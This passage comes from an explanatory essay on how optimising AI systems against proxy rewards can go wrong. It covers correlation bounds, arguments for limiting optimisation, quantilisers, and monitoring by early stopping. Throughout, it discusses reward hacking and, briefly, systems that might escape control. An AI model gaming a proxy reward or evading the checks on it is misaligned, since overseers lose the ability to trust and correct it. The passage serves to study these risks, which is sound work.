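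The proof builds a convenient proxy, a small multiple of the true reward plus normally distributed noise. Suppose one policy is worth 1, another −1, and the machine starts by choosing between them at random. If the multiple is a tenth, the expected true value at first rises by 0.1 for each unit of pressure. With unlimited pressure, the machine picks the better policy about 56 percent of the time, for an expected value of 0.11. More pressure is never harmful in this example, so there is no "just right" amount. The theorem shows that a little pressure can help, but it doesn't locate a peak or apply to every proxy designers might have.

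The same mathematics gives designers a more practical test, which is to score a sample of ordinary behaviour on both the proxy and the true value. A little optimisation pressure helps on average if the two tend to rise together across the starting policies, and does harm if they tend to move in opposite directions. But passing the test shows only that it is safe to start optimising. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, some proxies correlated positively with the true reward and still led to worse results in agents with larger networks.

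Laidlaw and colleagues' bound goes further by using the correlation between a proxy and the true goal to limit how selective a system should be. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the top half by proxy score is certain to beat the base distribution on average when the correlation is above 0.60. This threshold rises to 0.81 for the top 10 percent and 0.96 for the top 1 percent. These figures cover the worst case, and weaker correlations are enough when the errors are well behaved.

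The correlation is hard to measure. With the sticking sensor, the proxy's real correlation with true value is only 0.30, because a few huge errors dominate its variance. A sample of 100 options would usually miss these errors and show a correlation of 1, so a designer relying on it would set almost no limit.

### A limit on principle

Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a limit even though nobody can find the right one. They begin with what they call the *objective satisfaction assumption*, the belief that training produces a model that actually satisfies its objective. They argue that this is almost never true, because of three kinds of error:

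- *Approximation error* arises because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly.

- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the world. A program that learned to recognise insects in photographs with leafy backgrounds may fail when the background changes.

- *Optimisation error* arises because training ends before it finds the best possible weights.

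Even a perfect objective would therefore produce an imperfect model, and real objectives are imperfect too. Since the true goal can't be written down, nobody can calculate in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers must limit optimisation on principle, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

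The failure of the objective satisfaction assumption adds less to this argument than it seems to. A single misclassified photograph is enough to make the assumption false, so this doesn't show that the errors are large or dangerous. Some errors may help. Engineers deliberately increase optimisation error when they stop training early, and an agent that never learned the best way to minimise power cuts might leave the grid's safety limits alone.

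Developers can sometimes notice a breaking point in time even when they couldn't have located it beforehand. They can collect new human judgements during training and stop when results get worse. In the gold-model experiments, researchers could even predict the peak score for a proxy of a given size. OpenAI didn't foresee the problem with its GPT-4o update, but began to withdraw the update within three days. Such monitoring works when harm is gradual, visible and reversible. It works much less well when behaviour changes suddenly, as in the traffic simulation, and not at all if the first failure lets a system escape control.

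A better argument for a limit, when failure is irreversible, doesn't require anyone to know the breaking point. Suppose that each doubling of optimisation pressure brings 1 unit of benefit and has a 2 percent chance of crossing the breaking point. Another doubling is worthwhile only if crossing that point would do less than 50 units of harm. If it would do a million, the chance would have to be below one in a million. Uncertainty about the breaking point therefore justifies a strict limit for a system that could cause a permanent catastrophe, but not for a spam filter. The argument relies on estimates of probability and harm, which people will dispute, so it doesn't produce one limit for all general-purpose systems.

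Maier and colleagues also do not explain where to set their limit. A safety margin has to be measured from some point, and they argue that nobody can locate that point. A limit set without knowing it could be far too strict or already too loose.

A limit on training doesn't restrict how hard a finished system searches. Developers could stop training early and then let the model compare a million plans for a single task, or work on it for days. They would need a separate limit on how many plans it compares, how long it runs or what actions it can take.

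### What a limit gives up

Marklund and colleagues interpret both early stopping and penalties for departing from ordinary behaviour as limits on how much an agent learns about its environment. An agent that knows less has fewer ways to cause a catastrophe, but also fewer ways to do something valuable. They call reducing the risk without losing capability an important open problem.

Limiting optimisation sacrifices more performance when good plans are rarer. Choosing from the best tenth of ordinary human replies to customers' emails might be a large improvement, and it would raise expected harm at most tenfold. But if ordinary behaviour produced a successful plan for curing a disease one time in a trillion, a quantiliser would need a q of about two in a trillion to have an even chance of choosing it. The upper bound on expected harm would then be 500 billion times the base distribution's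 expected harm, which is useless unless the base is extraordinarily safe.

Taylor's partial answer is to require low impact only within a chosen domain, so that the agent can have a large effect elsewhere. Designers then have to decide which domains need protection, and they may miss one. They could instead divide the search for a cure into fairly ordinary steps, but choosing from the top tenth of options twelve times in a row can make a sequence of actions a trillion times more likely than it was under the base distribution.
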